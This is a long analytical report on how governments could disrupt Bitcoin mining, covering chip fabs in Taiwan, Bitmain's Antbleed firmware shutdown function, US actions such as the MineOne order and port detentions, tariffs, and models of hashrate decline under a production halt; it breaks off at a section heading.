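An army that captures a fab gets the building and the machines, but chipmaking also depends on people and deliveries from outside. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its fabs rely on a constant connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and fault diagnosis. Liu had an obvious interest in discouraging an attack, but TSMC's own accidents show that his description of this dependence is accurate.

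In August 2018, a computer virus on a new machine stopped some TSMC fabs for up to three days. The following January, a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print patterns on wafers, ruined so many wafers that TSMC expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter. TSMC had these problems in peacetime, with expert staff and helpful suppliers. An occupier would face worse ones, and the engineers might flee, refuse to work or quietly do the work badly. An occupier would also have difficulty powering the fabs, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only a couple of weeks' worth of natural gas, its largest source of electricity.

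Some chipmakers, however, have kept producing through disruptions to foreign supplies or support. In July 2019 Japan tightened exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea, but Samsung kept producing by using stocks, other sources and imports that Japan still licensed. Chinese fabs lost the help of American engineers in October 2022, yet SMIC's factories were nearly full in mid-2026. But SMIC had loyal staff and could still buy many foreign parts, whereas a captured fab might lose its workforce and all its foreign suppliers in the same week. It could perhaps finish some of the wafers already in progress, but it would struggle to sustain normal production.

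Equipment makers may also be able to disable their machines remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do this to its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Neither ASML nor TSMC has publicly demonstrated this capability, and an occupier might prevent its use by cutting the network connection first. But EUV machines need frequent servicing and parts that only ASML and its suppliers provide, so a machine that was not remotely disabled would still probably fail later.

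An occupier with enough cooperative staff might restart an older line sooner than a 3 nm one, because a fab can make 7 nm mining chips without EUV, as SMIC did for MinerVa. Mining machines built with those chips would need very cheap electricity to make money at late-2026 prices.

### Do the fabs protect Taiwan?

The idea that Taiwan's chip fabs protect it from attack is called the "silicon shield", after a 2001 book by the journalist Craig Addison. He argued that China would hurt its own electronics industry, which depended on Taiwan, by attacking the island, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend the source of its chips. Supporters add that China could not make use of the fabs if it seized them. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that TSMC could not keep producing without foreign equipment such as ASML's, so there was no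 need to plan on destroying its fabs.

Others think the fabs make Taiwan a more tempting target. Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Chinese state-linked think tank, said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West sanctioned China as it had Russia. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued in a 2021 article for the US Army War College's journal that Taiwan should credibly threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, so that conquest would badly hurt China. Taiwanese officials have rejected suggestions that anyone should blow up the fabs.

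The two sides disagree partly about what China would want from Taiwan's fabs. The fabs' dependence on foreign suppliers is a good reason not to attack if China wants them working, but a poor one if it would settle for depriving its rivals of chips, since a disabled fab would do that too. The shield also depends on China losing more than it gains from an attack. American export controls have cut Chinese companies off from many of TSMC's best chips, so China would lose less if production stopped. New fabs in Arizona and Japan will slowly reduce how much other countries would lose.

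Neither side can prove its case by pointing out that China hasn't invaded, because fear of military defeat would explain that just as well. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, so chips are unlikely to be its main motive for invading or for holding back. Mining chips make up only around 1% of TSMC's sales and would hardly affect the decision.

### What a government must hold besides the building

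A government that works with a willing foundry already has most of what the table lists. An invader may have almost none of it at first. A government that takes over only a head office can find that some of it is in another country, as the Dutch government did.

| What it must hold | Who normally has it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced engineers who are willing to work | The foundry | Yields fall and faults go unrepaired |
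| Masks and process settings for a particular mining chip | The foundry, on the designer's behalf | A new design needs a new tape-out |
| Several months' supply of blank wafers, photoresist, gases and other chemicals | Suppliers, many of them in Japan | Production stops when stocks run out |
| Spare parts, servicing and working machine software | Equipment makers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Machines fail one by one, EUV machines probably first |
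| Steady electricity and very pure water | Local utilities and the fab's own plant | An interruption can ruin wafers in progress |
| Packaging and testing outside an opponent's reach | The foundry or a packaging company | Wafers pile up, as Nexperia's did |
| Technical documents for the chip, and control software | The designer | Engineers must work out how to operate the chip |
| Circuit boards, power supplies and cooling | Machine makers and their suppliers, many of them in China | There are chips but no mining machines |
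| Legal authority that courts will uphold, and money for compensation | The government's own legislature and treasury | Owners sue, and managers may stop cooperating |
| Four to six months without interruption | Nobody, in a war | Only chips that were nearly finished come out |

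## Stopping or controlling machines after the chips are made

A finished mining machine still has to cross a border, connect to a power grid and run software, so governments without fabs have several chances to interfere. They can hold the machine at customs, tax it, or force a foreign company to sell a mining site. They can also ban mining on their territory, as China did in 2021. But the manufacturer writes the firmware, the software built into the machine, so control through firmware goes to whichever government has authority over the manufacturer. For most machines that is China, because Bitmain made them.

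### Antbleed and control through firmware

A Bitmain Antminer has a small control board whose firmware collects work from the mining pool, passes it to the hashing chips and sets their speed and voltage. Anyone who can change the firmware can stop the machine, or send its earnings to someone else, without altering a chip.

In April 2017 an anonymous critic revealed a remote shutdown function in Antminer firmware and named it Antbleed. Every one to eleven minutes, the machine contacted a server at an address that Bitmain controlled and sent its serial number, MAC address and IP address. If the server returned "false", the machine stopped mining. Owners could confirm this by redirecting a machine to a test server that always returned "false".

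Bitmain could have matched the serial numbers to its sales records and shut down one customer's machines without affecting anyone else's. The connection also had no authentication, so anyone who intercepted the traffic or took over the address could have shut down machines too. The critic estimated that up to 70% of the world's mining equipment might be exposed. But the function could only identify and stop a machine, and gave Bitmain no general access to the owner's network.

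Bitmain replied within a day that it had meant the function to let owners shut down machines that had been stolen or that a hosting company refused to return. It said it had never finished the feature and had left the code in by mistake. It then released firmware without the code. The code had been in a public repository, which makes a secret plan less likely, but Bitmain hadn't told owners about the function or given them a way to turn it off. Its critics had motives of their own, since Bitmain was then a main party in a bitter dispute over Bitcoin's rules. None of them showed that it had ever used Antbleed against a customer.

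Owners could block Antbleed by adding one line to the machine's settings. A firewall that lets machines contact only the pool and the owner's management software gives broader protection. Many owners also replace Bitmain's firmware with firmware from another company, such as Braiins or Luxor. This removes Bitmain's main program from the control board, but the owner must then trust the new supplier, whose firmware may also accept remote commands. Bitmain has made the replacement harder on newer models by locking the control board.

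The Cambridge survey found that 44.4% of miners used the stock firmware that came with their machines. If that share also holds for Bitmain's 82% of the hashrate, about 36% of the network runs on Bitmain's own firmware. If Beijing ordered Bitmain to stop all those machines at once, and Bitmain could, blocks would arrive about every 16 minutes instead of every ten until owners changed their firmware or the difficulty adjusted.

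That is a worst case, because firewalls would protect some machines and nobody has publicly shown that current firmware contains such a function. It would also probably work only once, since few owners would trust Bitmain's firmware afterwards.

### The order against MineOne

MineOne, a company with majority Chinese ownership, bought 12 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in June 2022 and built a mining site there. The land is within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates Minuteman III nuclear missiles. MineOne didn't notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. CFIUS found out through a tip from the public.

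On 13 May 2024 President Biden issued an order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (2024), that gave MineOne 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell the land. It also barred "physical or logical access" in the meantime, so MineOne couldn't operate the machines remotely. Biden used a section of the Defense Production Act, which also lets a president move an order to the front of a factory's queue. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024), no president had previously used the wider authority over real estate that Congress gave CFIUS in 2018.

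The official grounds were the site's location and its foreign equipment, which the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne Cloud Computing* (2024) calls "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities". The Treasury neither accused MineOne of spying nor described a flaw in the machines. CFIUS can accept safeguards instead of requiring a sale, but it concluded that no agreement with MineOne would be both effective and possible to monitor.

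Two months later, at a Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren questioned Paul Rosen, the Treasury official responsible for investment security. Rosen confirmed that it is possible to use foreign-owned mines for espionage, according to Senator Warren's office (2024). Warren said that Chinese citizens owned a third of the mining facilities in the United States.

The order against MineOne had almost no effect on Bitcoin mining as a whole. The company could install its machines somewhere less sensitive, and the order doesn't forbid the site's next owner from using the same models. CoStar's *Wyoming Data Center Site Up for Grabs After US Bans China-Controlled Firm* (2024) reports that a Las Vegas company already had an agreement to buy the property, while the local development organisation considered reclaiming it. A security review can determine who owns a site, but it is a slow way to control machines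 because each case needs its own investigation.

### Detentions at the ports

In November 2024 the trade outlet Blockspace reported that US Customs and Border Protection was holding Antminers at ports, mainly the recent S21 and T21 models. Customs officers told importers that they were acting for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which limits the radio interference that electronic equipment, including mining machines, can give off. By early 2025 importers were also reporting holds on MicroBT and Canaan machines.

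The government published no count of the machines held at customs. Taras Kulyk, chief executive of the hardware broker Synteq Digital, told Reuters in March 2025 that as many as 10,000 had been stuck at one point and that customs had so far released thousands of them. Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor said that only a small minority of the shipments he knew of had been released.

If all 10,000 machines were S21s, at 200 TH/s each, they could have added 2 EH/s, or about 0.25% of the network's hashrate. At a hashprice of $50, their owners were losing about $100,000 in revenue a day while also paying for storage. A hold like this can badly hurt a few importers without visibly affecting Bitcoin.

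The reason for the holds is still unclear. Bitmain calls them routine FCC checks. The holds started within weeks of the discovery that a Huawei processor contained a TSMC chip from Sophgo, a company linked to Bitmain, so many in the industry suspected a connection. Later reports that investigators had examined machines at the ports suggest that radio rules were not the only concern. Both explanations could be true, because customs could stop a shipment on FCC grounds and let another agency inspect it.

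### Operation Red Sunset

In November 2025 Bloomberg, citing a US official and six other people, reported that the Department of Homeland Security had led an investigation of Bitmain called Operation Red Sunset. The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025) summarises the report. Investigators wanted to know whether anyone could manipulate the machines remotely to spy or to damage the power grid. They inspected chips and firmware from machines stopped at the ports and, according to Tom's Hardware, took some of the machines apart. They also looked into unpaid tariffs. Officials wouldn't say what the investigation had found.

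Bitmain said it knew of no such investigation and called the claim that it could control machines remotely "unequivocally false". The denial could still be consistent with Antbleed, which the company says it removed in 2017.

A few months earlier, the Senate Intelligence Committee had made a much stronger claim in *Senate Report 119-51* (2025), that Bitmain staff in China can control the machines remotely. Its only stated evidence is a 2023 New York Times article, which says that Bitmain confirmed after a discovery in 2017 that it could have done so. The discovery was apparently Antbleed, an old function that Bitmain says it removed, so it is weak evidence about machines on sale eight years later. The committee may also have had classified evidence, but it cites none in this passage.

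The claim about the power grid is plausible in principle, because a grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second, but it depends on the size of the attack. The committee puts a typical mine at 10,000 machines. At 3.5 kilowatts each, they draw 35 megawatts, and grids routinely cope with losses of that size. Engineers at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, have estimated that the grid could withstand a sudden loss of about 2,600 megawatts of demand. An attacker would have to switch off about 75 such mines in Texas at once to reach that limit. Many owners already switch their machines off remotely when electricity is expensive, so the existence of a remote switch doesn't show that the manufacturer can use it.

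The committee directed the intelligence agencies to work with law enforcement to shut down Chinese mining operations that threaten national security. Under the final agreement on that year's intelligence law, the executive branch "shall comply with" the directions in the committee's report, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). But the direction applies to mines that Chinese owners operate and does not ban an American company from running Bitmain machines.

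The investigation's current status is uncertain. Wang (2025), in *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain over national security concerns*, reports that meetings between agencies stopped in May 2025 after the White House restructured the National Security Council. That November, Homeland Security refused to comment on "open and active investigations", which suggests, but does not confirm, that the case was still open. Since then, no agency is known to have published findings, charged Bitmain or banned its machines.

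### Warren's questions about American Bitcoin

In August 2025, American Bitcoin, a mining company co-founded by President Trump's son Eric, bought about 16,000 Bitmain machines for $314 million. The machines have a combined hashrate of about 14 EH/s. The company pledged bitcoin to Bitmain instead of paying cash, on terms that some industry experts considered unusually generous. American Bitcoin told Bloomberg that it had tested the hardware extensively and found nothing that would allow remote access. Both companies have an obvious interest in that result.

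On 26 March 2026 Warren wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted on its website. She asked for six things, with answers due by 9 April:

- the Commerce Department's communications with Bitmain
- its communications with American Bitcoin
- its communications with the president's immediate family
- its plans for dealing with security risks from Bitmain and other Chinese-linked mining equipment, now that it had put Sophgo on the Entity List
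- its view on whether mining machines from a foreign adversary could be a risk under its rules on communications technology
- the steps it had taken to protect security decisions from companies with business ties to the Trump family

The requests for communications cover 20 January to 26 March 2025, a period that ended about five months before the $314 million purchase. Warren may have meant 2026, since the letter is dated 26 March 2026. The department could fully answer the requests as written without disclosing anything about the deal.

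As a senator from the minority party, Warren can't compel a reply, and the department had not commented when the Turkish news report *Trump'ın Bitcoin şirketi senato radarına girdi* (2026) appeared. By then American Bitcoin had about 89,000 machines. Warren's letter shows a conflict of interest that could discourage officials from acting against Bitmain. It doesn't show that anyone interfered in the investigation, and the conflict doesn't affect the machines' security.

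U.S. rules on communications technology offer a stronger tool than port inspections. They let the Commerce Department ban whole classes of transactions with companies from a foreign adversary. In 2024 the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and, after a grace period, from updating the copies already there. A similar ban on Bitmain could stop both sales of new machines and firmware updates. Existing machines would keep running, but their owners would need another source of security fixes.

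Washington has recently restricted other kinds of equipment. In July 2026 it barred new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots from receiving the regulatory approval they need for sale (Li, 2026, *US blocks new foreign-made robots and power inverters in AI security crackdown*). A week later, *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) reported that the administration was considering an import ban on Chinese data-centre equipment. It isn't clear whether such a ban would include mining machines. If the government used the approval process against mining machines, it would block new models first and leave approved ones on sale.

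### Tariffs and disputes over origin

In 2018 US customs classified the Antminer S9 as electrical machinery rather than a computer. Importers then owed an ordinary duty of 2.6% on machines from China, plus a 25% tariff that the first Trump administration had imposed under Section 301 of the Trade Act over Chinese trade practices. They owed only the 2.6% on machines from other countries. Chinese manufacturers responded by assembling machines in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand for American customers.

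In 2025 President Trump used an emergency powers law to put new tariffs on machines from all four countries, with a higher rate for China. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law doesn't authorise tariffs. Trump replaced the 2025 tariffs with a temporary worldwide tariff, initially 10%, which can last only 150 days unless Congress extends it. The table adds up the rates on a complete machine, assuming no exemption applies.

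| Where the machine comes from | Late 2018 | August 2025 | Late February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27.6% | 57.6% | 37.6% |
| Indonesia, Malaysia or Thailand | 2.6% | 21.6% | 12.6% |

At American Bitcoin's price, 1 PH/s of mining machines costs about $22,400, and the 21.6% tariff would add about $4,800. In November 2025, a miner with 15 J/TH machines and electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour earned a margin of $21.82 a day on 1 PH/s, so it would have needed more than seven months to earn back the tariff, which competitors in other countries didn't pay. A tariff on mining machines therefore partly hurts the country that imposes it, because it makes that country's own miners less competitive.

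The court's ruling left the Section 301 tariff on Chinese goods in place, so a machine's origin still matters. For this tariff, a product's country of origin is generally the last country where work substantially transformed it into something new. This rule is hard to apply to a machine with Taiwanese chips, Chinese circuit boards and final assembly in Malaysia. If the work in Malaysia consists only of putting finished boards into a case, customs may decide that the machine is still Chinese.

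At least two large American-listed miners have received customs bills that treat their machines as Chinese. CleanSpark said in 2025 that it might owe about $185 million if customs treated all its disputed imports since April 2024 this way. IREN is contesting about $100 million on machines it imported between April 2024 and February 2025. Both companies deny that the machines came from China. These are commercial disputes about origin and tax, not about whether the machines are secure.

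The Senate Intelligence Committee alleges that customs officers have found widespread fraud, including false descriptions and values, and that the government may have lost as much as $10 billion. The committee doesn't explain the estimate, which looks high. At a 27.6% duty rate, $10 billion in unpaid duty would mean about $36 billion of Chinese machines. At American Bitcoin's price, all the hashrate in the world at the end of 2025 would have cost about $23 billion. The estimate isn't impossible, because machines were more expensive in earlier years and miners have replaced many of them, but it is about 35 times the amounts in the two companies' disputes combined.

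The semiconductor tariff that Trump announced in January 2026 had little effect on mining. It placed a 25% duty on a narrow group of AI processors, defined by computing performance and memory speed, that does not include mining chips. The administration said a broader chip tariff might follow. If that tariff covered chips inside finished goods, it could apply to mining machines wherever manufacturers assembled them.

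### What American assembly changes

All three leading manufacturers have started or planned assembly in the United States. In 2023, MicroBT agreed to supply the American miner Riot Platforms with about 33,000 machines from a US facility. Bitmain announced an American production line in December 2024. In July 2025, it told Bloomberg that it would open a factory in Texas or Florida, employ about 250 local workers and reach full production during 2026. Canaan also began assembling machines in the United States in 2025, but it treated the work as a trial because tariffs kept changing.

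Assembling mining machines in the United States avoids the tariff on complete machines, although imported boards and other parts can still be subject to tariffs. Customs can also no longer stop finished machines at a port, delivery is faster, and repairs are easier. American miners would be better protected if Malaysia or Thailand restricted exports of mining machines.

The chips still come from TSMC or Samsung, however, and the design and firmware from the manufacturer. A Bitmain factory in Texas would stop production if Taiwan withheld the chips, just as one in Malaysia would. China could also tell Bitmain to stop supplying boards and designs. The US government would have authority only over the building and its staff, which would put it in much the same position as the Dutch government with Nexperia.

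The *Mined in America Act*, which Senators Bill Cassidy and Cynthia Lummis introduced in March 2026, addresses who makes mining machines as well as where they are made. According to Senator Cassidy's office (2026), the bill would create a voluntary certificate for mining sites and pools, and certified sites would have to phase out machines made by companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Bitcoin Magazine reports that the goal is full compliance by the end of the decade. A machine that Bitmain assembled in Texas would probably still have to be phased out, because assembling it there wouldn't change who owns Bitmain.

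Bitmain and MicroBT together made 97% of the machines in the Cambridge survey, so certified miners would have to replace almost all their machines. American designers such as Proto could supply some of the replacements, but only if a foundry, most likely in Taiwan or South Korea, made them enough chips.

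## Estimating what a production halt would do to the network

If TSMC and Samsung stopped making mining chips, the machines already running would keep hashing. The network would shrink only as machines broke or their owners retired them, so the effect of a halt depends mostly on how fast that happens. The evidence on this rate is poor, but it is good enough to distinguish a loss over months from one over years.

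### The basic estimate

Think of the network as a stock of machines, with new ones flowing in and worn-out ones flowing out. If the inflow stops, the hashrate after t years is:

H₀ × (1 − d)^t

Here H₀ is the hashrate at the start and d is the share lost each year to failure and retirement. If H₀ is 1,000 EH/s and d is 15%, the network has 850 EH/s after one year, 723 after two and 614 after three.

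The starting hashrate is itself an estimate, which analysts infer from how fast blocks arrive, and that is partly luck. The typical error is around 8% over one day, or about 144 blocks, and about 2% over a full 2,016-block adjustment period. Some published figures also conflict for no obvious reason. The Block's *Bitcoin price recovery unlikely to lure AI-focused miners back, CoinShares says* (2026) puts the network at 750 EH/s, while Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout* puts it at 920 EH/s, although both cover the same September 2026 report from the investment firm CoinShares.

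The difficulty setting gives a steadier estimate of the network's hash rate. BTC Mining Markets lists a difficulty of 145.09 trillion from 27 November 2026, which corresponds to 1,039 EH/s if blocks take ten minutes. That is close to the 1,035 EH/s that *Bitcoin Kurs* reports for 21 November and within the range of 1,000 to 1,100 EH/s in the Turkish news report *Bitcoin ağındaki işlem gücü kritik seviyede*.

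### How long machines last

The most useful evidence on lifetimes comes from two questions in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey. Miners expected to retire 11.1% of the network's hashrate in the second half of 2024. At that pace, the annual loss rate d would be about 21%. But they expected only 13.1% of the retired equipment to become waste, and planned to sell, repurpose or recycle the rest. If only the waste counts as lost, d is about 3%.

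Neither figure fits a production halt. The 21% is probably too high, because miners often retire a machine when they can buy a better one, and a machine that one company sells may keep hashing for another. The 3% is too low, because it leaves out machines recycled for their metal. It also describes a fleet that keeps receiving new machines. Without them, the average machine would get older every year and breakdowns would become more common. At a constant 3% a year, half of today's machines would still be running in 23 years, which is hard to believe.

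Electricity use allows a rough check on how fast miners remove old machines. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) gives preliminary Cambridge figures of 138 terawatt-hours a year in June 2024 and 190 in December 2025. Over the same 18 months, the hashrate rose from about 558 to 1,048 EH/s. If the machines miners added averaged 15 J/TH and the ones they removed averaged 28.2 J/TH, as the whole fleet did in June 2024, then miners removed about 106 EH/s of old machines, or 13% a year. The result is very sensitive to the efficiency assumed for the new machines. At 14 J/TH, the removal rate falls to 8% a year, and at 17 J/TH it rises to 27%. A rate of 15% is therefore a reasonable but rough middle value.

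| Yearly loss (d) | What it assumes | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Only machines that miners throw away are lost | 1,008 EH/s | 978 EH/s | 948 EH/s | 23 years |
| 15% | Middle value | 883 EH/s | 751 EH/s | 638 EH/s | 4.3 years |
| 21% | Every retired machine is lost | 821 EH/s | 648 EH/s | 512 EH/s | 2.9 years |

### Why the first years may be milder

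The decline would start late because designers have unsold stock and, unless the government also stopped work already in progress, chips on order would keep arriving for four to six months.

After that, the difficulty adjustment would help the miners who remained. If the network lost 15% of its hashrate and the bitcoin price stayed the same, each machine still running would earn about 18% more. Its electricity bill wouldn't change, so profit would rise faster than revenue. At the hashprice of late November 2026, the daily margin on 1 PH/s would grow from $7.70 to about $12.20 for a miner with 15 J/TH machines and power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owners would have good reason to repair machines they would otherwise have scrapped.

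Higher revenue would also bring old machines back. ForkLog reports an April 2026 estimate from Hashrate Index that 252 EH/s of old hardware had gone offline, while the network's average had fallen by only 62 EH/s, from 1,066 to 1,004. If both figures are right, newer machines had replaced most of the lost capacity, and a large reserve of old machines was idle. If all of it came back, that reserve would cover most of the 288 EH/s that the network would lose in the first two years of a halt at d = 15%. However, some of those machines are already scrap, and the rest use so much electricity that they would return only gradually, as revenue rose.

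Miners can also get more hashes from the same chip by changing the firmware's settings, but the chip then uses more electricity and wears out sooner. Cambridge notes that custom firmware can instead make machines last longer by reducing stress on their parts.

### What would make the decline steeper

A fall in the bitcoin price could remove hashrate much faster than wear does, as one did in 2026 while the factories were still running. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026) puts the network's average hashrate at 1,071 EH/s in the last quarter of 2025 and 957 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026, a drop of 10.6% in six months. By late July, hashrate had fallen to about 868 EH/s, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). By November it was back above 1,000 EH/s.

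By then, the network's hashrate was almost exactly what it had been in September 2025, when TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Report* (2025) recorded a monthly average of 1,034.76 EH/s. The new machines added over fourteen months had only replaced those that went offline. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* calls this the longest period in Bitcoin's history without a new difficulty record. An analyst therefore can't conclude from a stagnant hashrate that anyone has restricted chip supply.

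Another price fall during a halt would hurt more, because many miners have little margin left. On 4 December 2026 bitcoin traded at about $52,000, while the average miner needed roughly $62,000 to cover electricity, according to an estimate in *Bitcoin-Miner Aktien*. Owners who switch off machines for this reason can restart them if the price recovers, but some of their sites will no longer be available. CoinShares says that at least 35 EH/s is due to leave the publicly listed mining companies, several of which have leased their sites to AI firms for 15 years or more. Someone else could buy the machines but would have to find power for them.

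Bitcoin's rules will also cut miners' income, because the block reward halves every 210,000 blocks. At ten minutes a block, the next halving will come around April 2028. Transaction fees currently add only 0.61% to the reward, so they would offset almost none of the cut. If a halt began in late November 2026 and d was 15%, revenue per machine would be up by about 25% just before the halving. Just after it, at the same bitcoin price, revenue would be 37% below its starting level. The gain from falling difficulty might therefore last less than a year and a half.

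A halt could also make repairs harder. Fans and power supplies are fairly ordinary parts, but replacement hashing chips would have to come from broken machines. If China also stopped exporting circuit boards and control boards, owners would have to strip more machines to keep the others running.

### What China's ban did in two months

On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Provincial governments issued closure orders over the next month. Sichuan, one of the main mining provinces, told power companies on 18 June to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days.

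The difficulty setting corresponded to about 179 EH/s in mid-May and, after a record single cut of 28%, to about 98 EH/s in mid-July. The network had therefore lost 45% of its hashrate in two months. At d = 15%, a production halt would take 3.7 years to cause the same loss. TheEnergyMag gives a much lower minimum of 57.5 EH/s in June, which would mean a loss of about two-thirds. That figure probably reflects a single day when miners happened to find few blocks, since TheEnergyMag itself says the ban removed roughly half of the network.

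The recovery was nearly complete by December. Cambridge puts the hashrate at 168.2 EH/s at the end of 2021, up from 142.7 EH/s a year earlier. Some of the recovery came from new machines, but much of it from Chinese miners moving their old ones abroad.

Mining machines are easy to move. Bitmain's Antminer S19, a common model at the time, weighed 14.35 kg and computed 95 TH/s. Supplying the missing 81 EH/s with S19s alone would have taken about 850,000 machines weighing 12,000 tonnes in total, a modest load for a container ship. Many of the actual machines were older models, so the real weight was greater. Finding buildings and electricity for the machines took longer than shipping them.

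Miners who move to escape one government come under the authority of another. The United States became the largest host of mining machines, and many also went to Kazakhstan, where the government later rationed miners' electricity.

Some miners stayed in China. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance mapped mining by the internet addresses of miners who connected to a few large pools. China's share on the map fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped above 20% in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have built or found hidden sites on that scale in a month. More likely, many had never stopped and had hidden their locations with virtual private networks. The pools covered only about a third of the network, and the map also showed large shares in Germany and Ireland, where the researchers know of no significant mining. The zero was therefore almost certainly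 wrong, and the September figure is only approximate.

DigitalMoneyBox's *China Emerges As Second-Largest Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite Ban* (2022) reports the next Cambridge figures as 37.84% for the United States and 21.11% for China. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) puts China at about 145 EH/s in October 2025, or 14% of the network, amid rumours of police raids in Xinjiang. By mid-2026 the estimate had fallen to 115 EH/s, still more than the whole network had in July 2021.

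### Where the machines are now

The two main estimates of where mining takes place are the Cambridge survey and the more recent *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot 2026), published by Hashrate Index, the data service of the mining company Luxor. They differ widely, and the two years between them cannot explain most of the difference.

| Country | Hashrate Index, mid-2026 | Cambridge survey, June 2024 |
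|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.7% | 75.4% |
| Russia | 17.2% | 2.3% |
| China | 12.2% | No data |
| Paraguay | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Oman | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Canada | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| Ethiopia | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Indonesia | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Norway | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Cambridge surveyed companies, and American companies were much more willing to answer than Russian or Chinese ones. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) bases its estimate on data from mining pools, machine sales and firmware use. This method covers countries where nobody fills in surveys, but Hashrate Index has to decide how much weight to give each kind of data.

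Cambridge cites an outside estimate of 36% for the United States, which looks like a minimum for 2024. The surveyed firms ran 48% of the network, and the American share of that was 75.4%, or 36% of the whole network before counting American miners who didn't take part. The true share that year was probably above 36% and well below 75%. It may have fallen since, because several large American miners have been switching to AI.

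How much the US government could slow the network depends heavily on the country's actual share of mining. If it stopped all mining in the United States and that share was 36.7%, blocks would arrive about every 16 minutes, and the next difficulty adjustment would take up to about three weeks. If the share was 75.4%, blocks would take 41 minutes and the adjustment up to eight weeks.

Either way, a host government can act far faster than a government that controls a foundry. Power can also fail without a government order. Storms in North America briefly cut the network's hashrate to about 700 EH/s in January 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Records Second-Largest Difficulty Drop of 2026* (2026). Philpot estimates that Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes in February on its military and energy infrastructure.

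A host government has authority only over the machines on its territory, and a ban gives their owners a reason to move them elsewhere. To keep the machines off the network, the government would have to seize them or stop them at the border. It may also want the mining income for itself. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate then rose from 5 to 6 EH/s, apparently because the state does most of the mining there.

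### Who gains and who loses

A general halt would most clearly benefit the owners of existing machines. Their competitors couldn't expand, their share of the rewards would rise as other machines failed, and their equipment would resell for more. Owners of idle machines might gain the most in proportion, since hardware that is nearly worthless in late 2026 could become worth running again.

A halt would also tend to preserve the present distribution of mining among countries. The United States would keep its lead as long as its miners stayed in business. Countries still building a mining industry, such as Ethiopia, would have to buy used machines at higher prices.

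Chip designers would lose first, because they would have nothing to sell once their stock ran out. Canaan was already losing money in 2025, when its foundries were working normally. Bitdeer also mines, so a halt would both help and hurt it. By the second quarter of 2026 its machines were producing 63 EH/s, or 6.6% of the network, and they would earn more during a halt. But Bitdeer's growth had come from adding new machines of its own, and a halt would end that growth.

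Buyers of new machines lose their planned expansion and possibly their deposits, though in a weak market some might not mind. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific, an American miner that is moving into AI, paid $41.9 million (about $2.80 per TH/s) to cancel an order for 15 EH/s of 3 nm hardware from Block's Proto business. The machines were among the most efficient on the market.

### How long a halt would have to last

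If Taiwan alone stopped TSMC from making mining chips and the designers moved to Samsung, the move would take 16 to 24 months. Chips already in the pipeline would cover about the first six, so miners would go without new TSMC-based machines for 10 to 18 months. At d = 15%, the network would lose 13% to 22% of its hashrate if nobody else supplied machines in the meantime. That is similar to the losses in the price slump of 2026, from which the network largely recovered within months. The loss would be smaller in practice because MicroBT could keep buying from Samsung throughout.

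If South Korea joined the halt, the designers would have almost no other manufacturers to use. China's SMIC could supply about 21 EH/s a year if Beijing gave miners a tenth of its most advanced wafers, while the network would lose 156 EH/s in the first year without deliveries. The two governments would still have to maintain the halt for more than two years to remove a quarter of the hashrate, and for almost five to remove half, again allowing six months for chips in the pipeline. If fewer machines wore out each year, it would take longer.

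A threat to halt production could affect companies long before a halt could shrink the network. In the 2021 chip shortage, the price of new machines roughly tripled within months. A government that wanted concessions from Bitmain could expect an answer within a quarter or two if miners were eager to buy. In 2026, when Core Scientific was paying to get out of its order, the same threat would have given a government much less leverage.

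## Estimating whether diverted chips could overpower the network

A state that keeps new chips for itself, instead of only stopping production, gains hashrate while everyone else's machines wear out. If it computes more hashes than all other miners combined, it can carry out a majority attack (also called a 51% attack). With production near its 2025 rate, gaining that majority would take more than two years, about 10 gigawatts of electricity, and the output of both TSMC and Samsung.

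### What a majority can and cannot do

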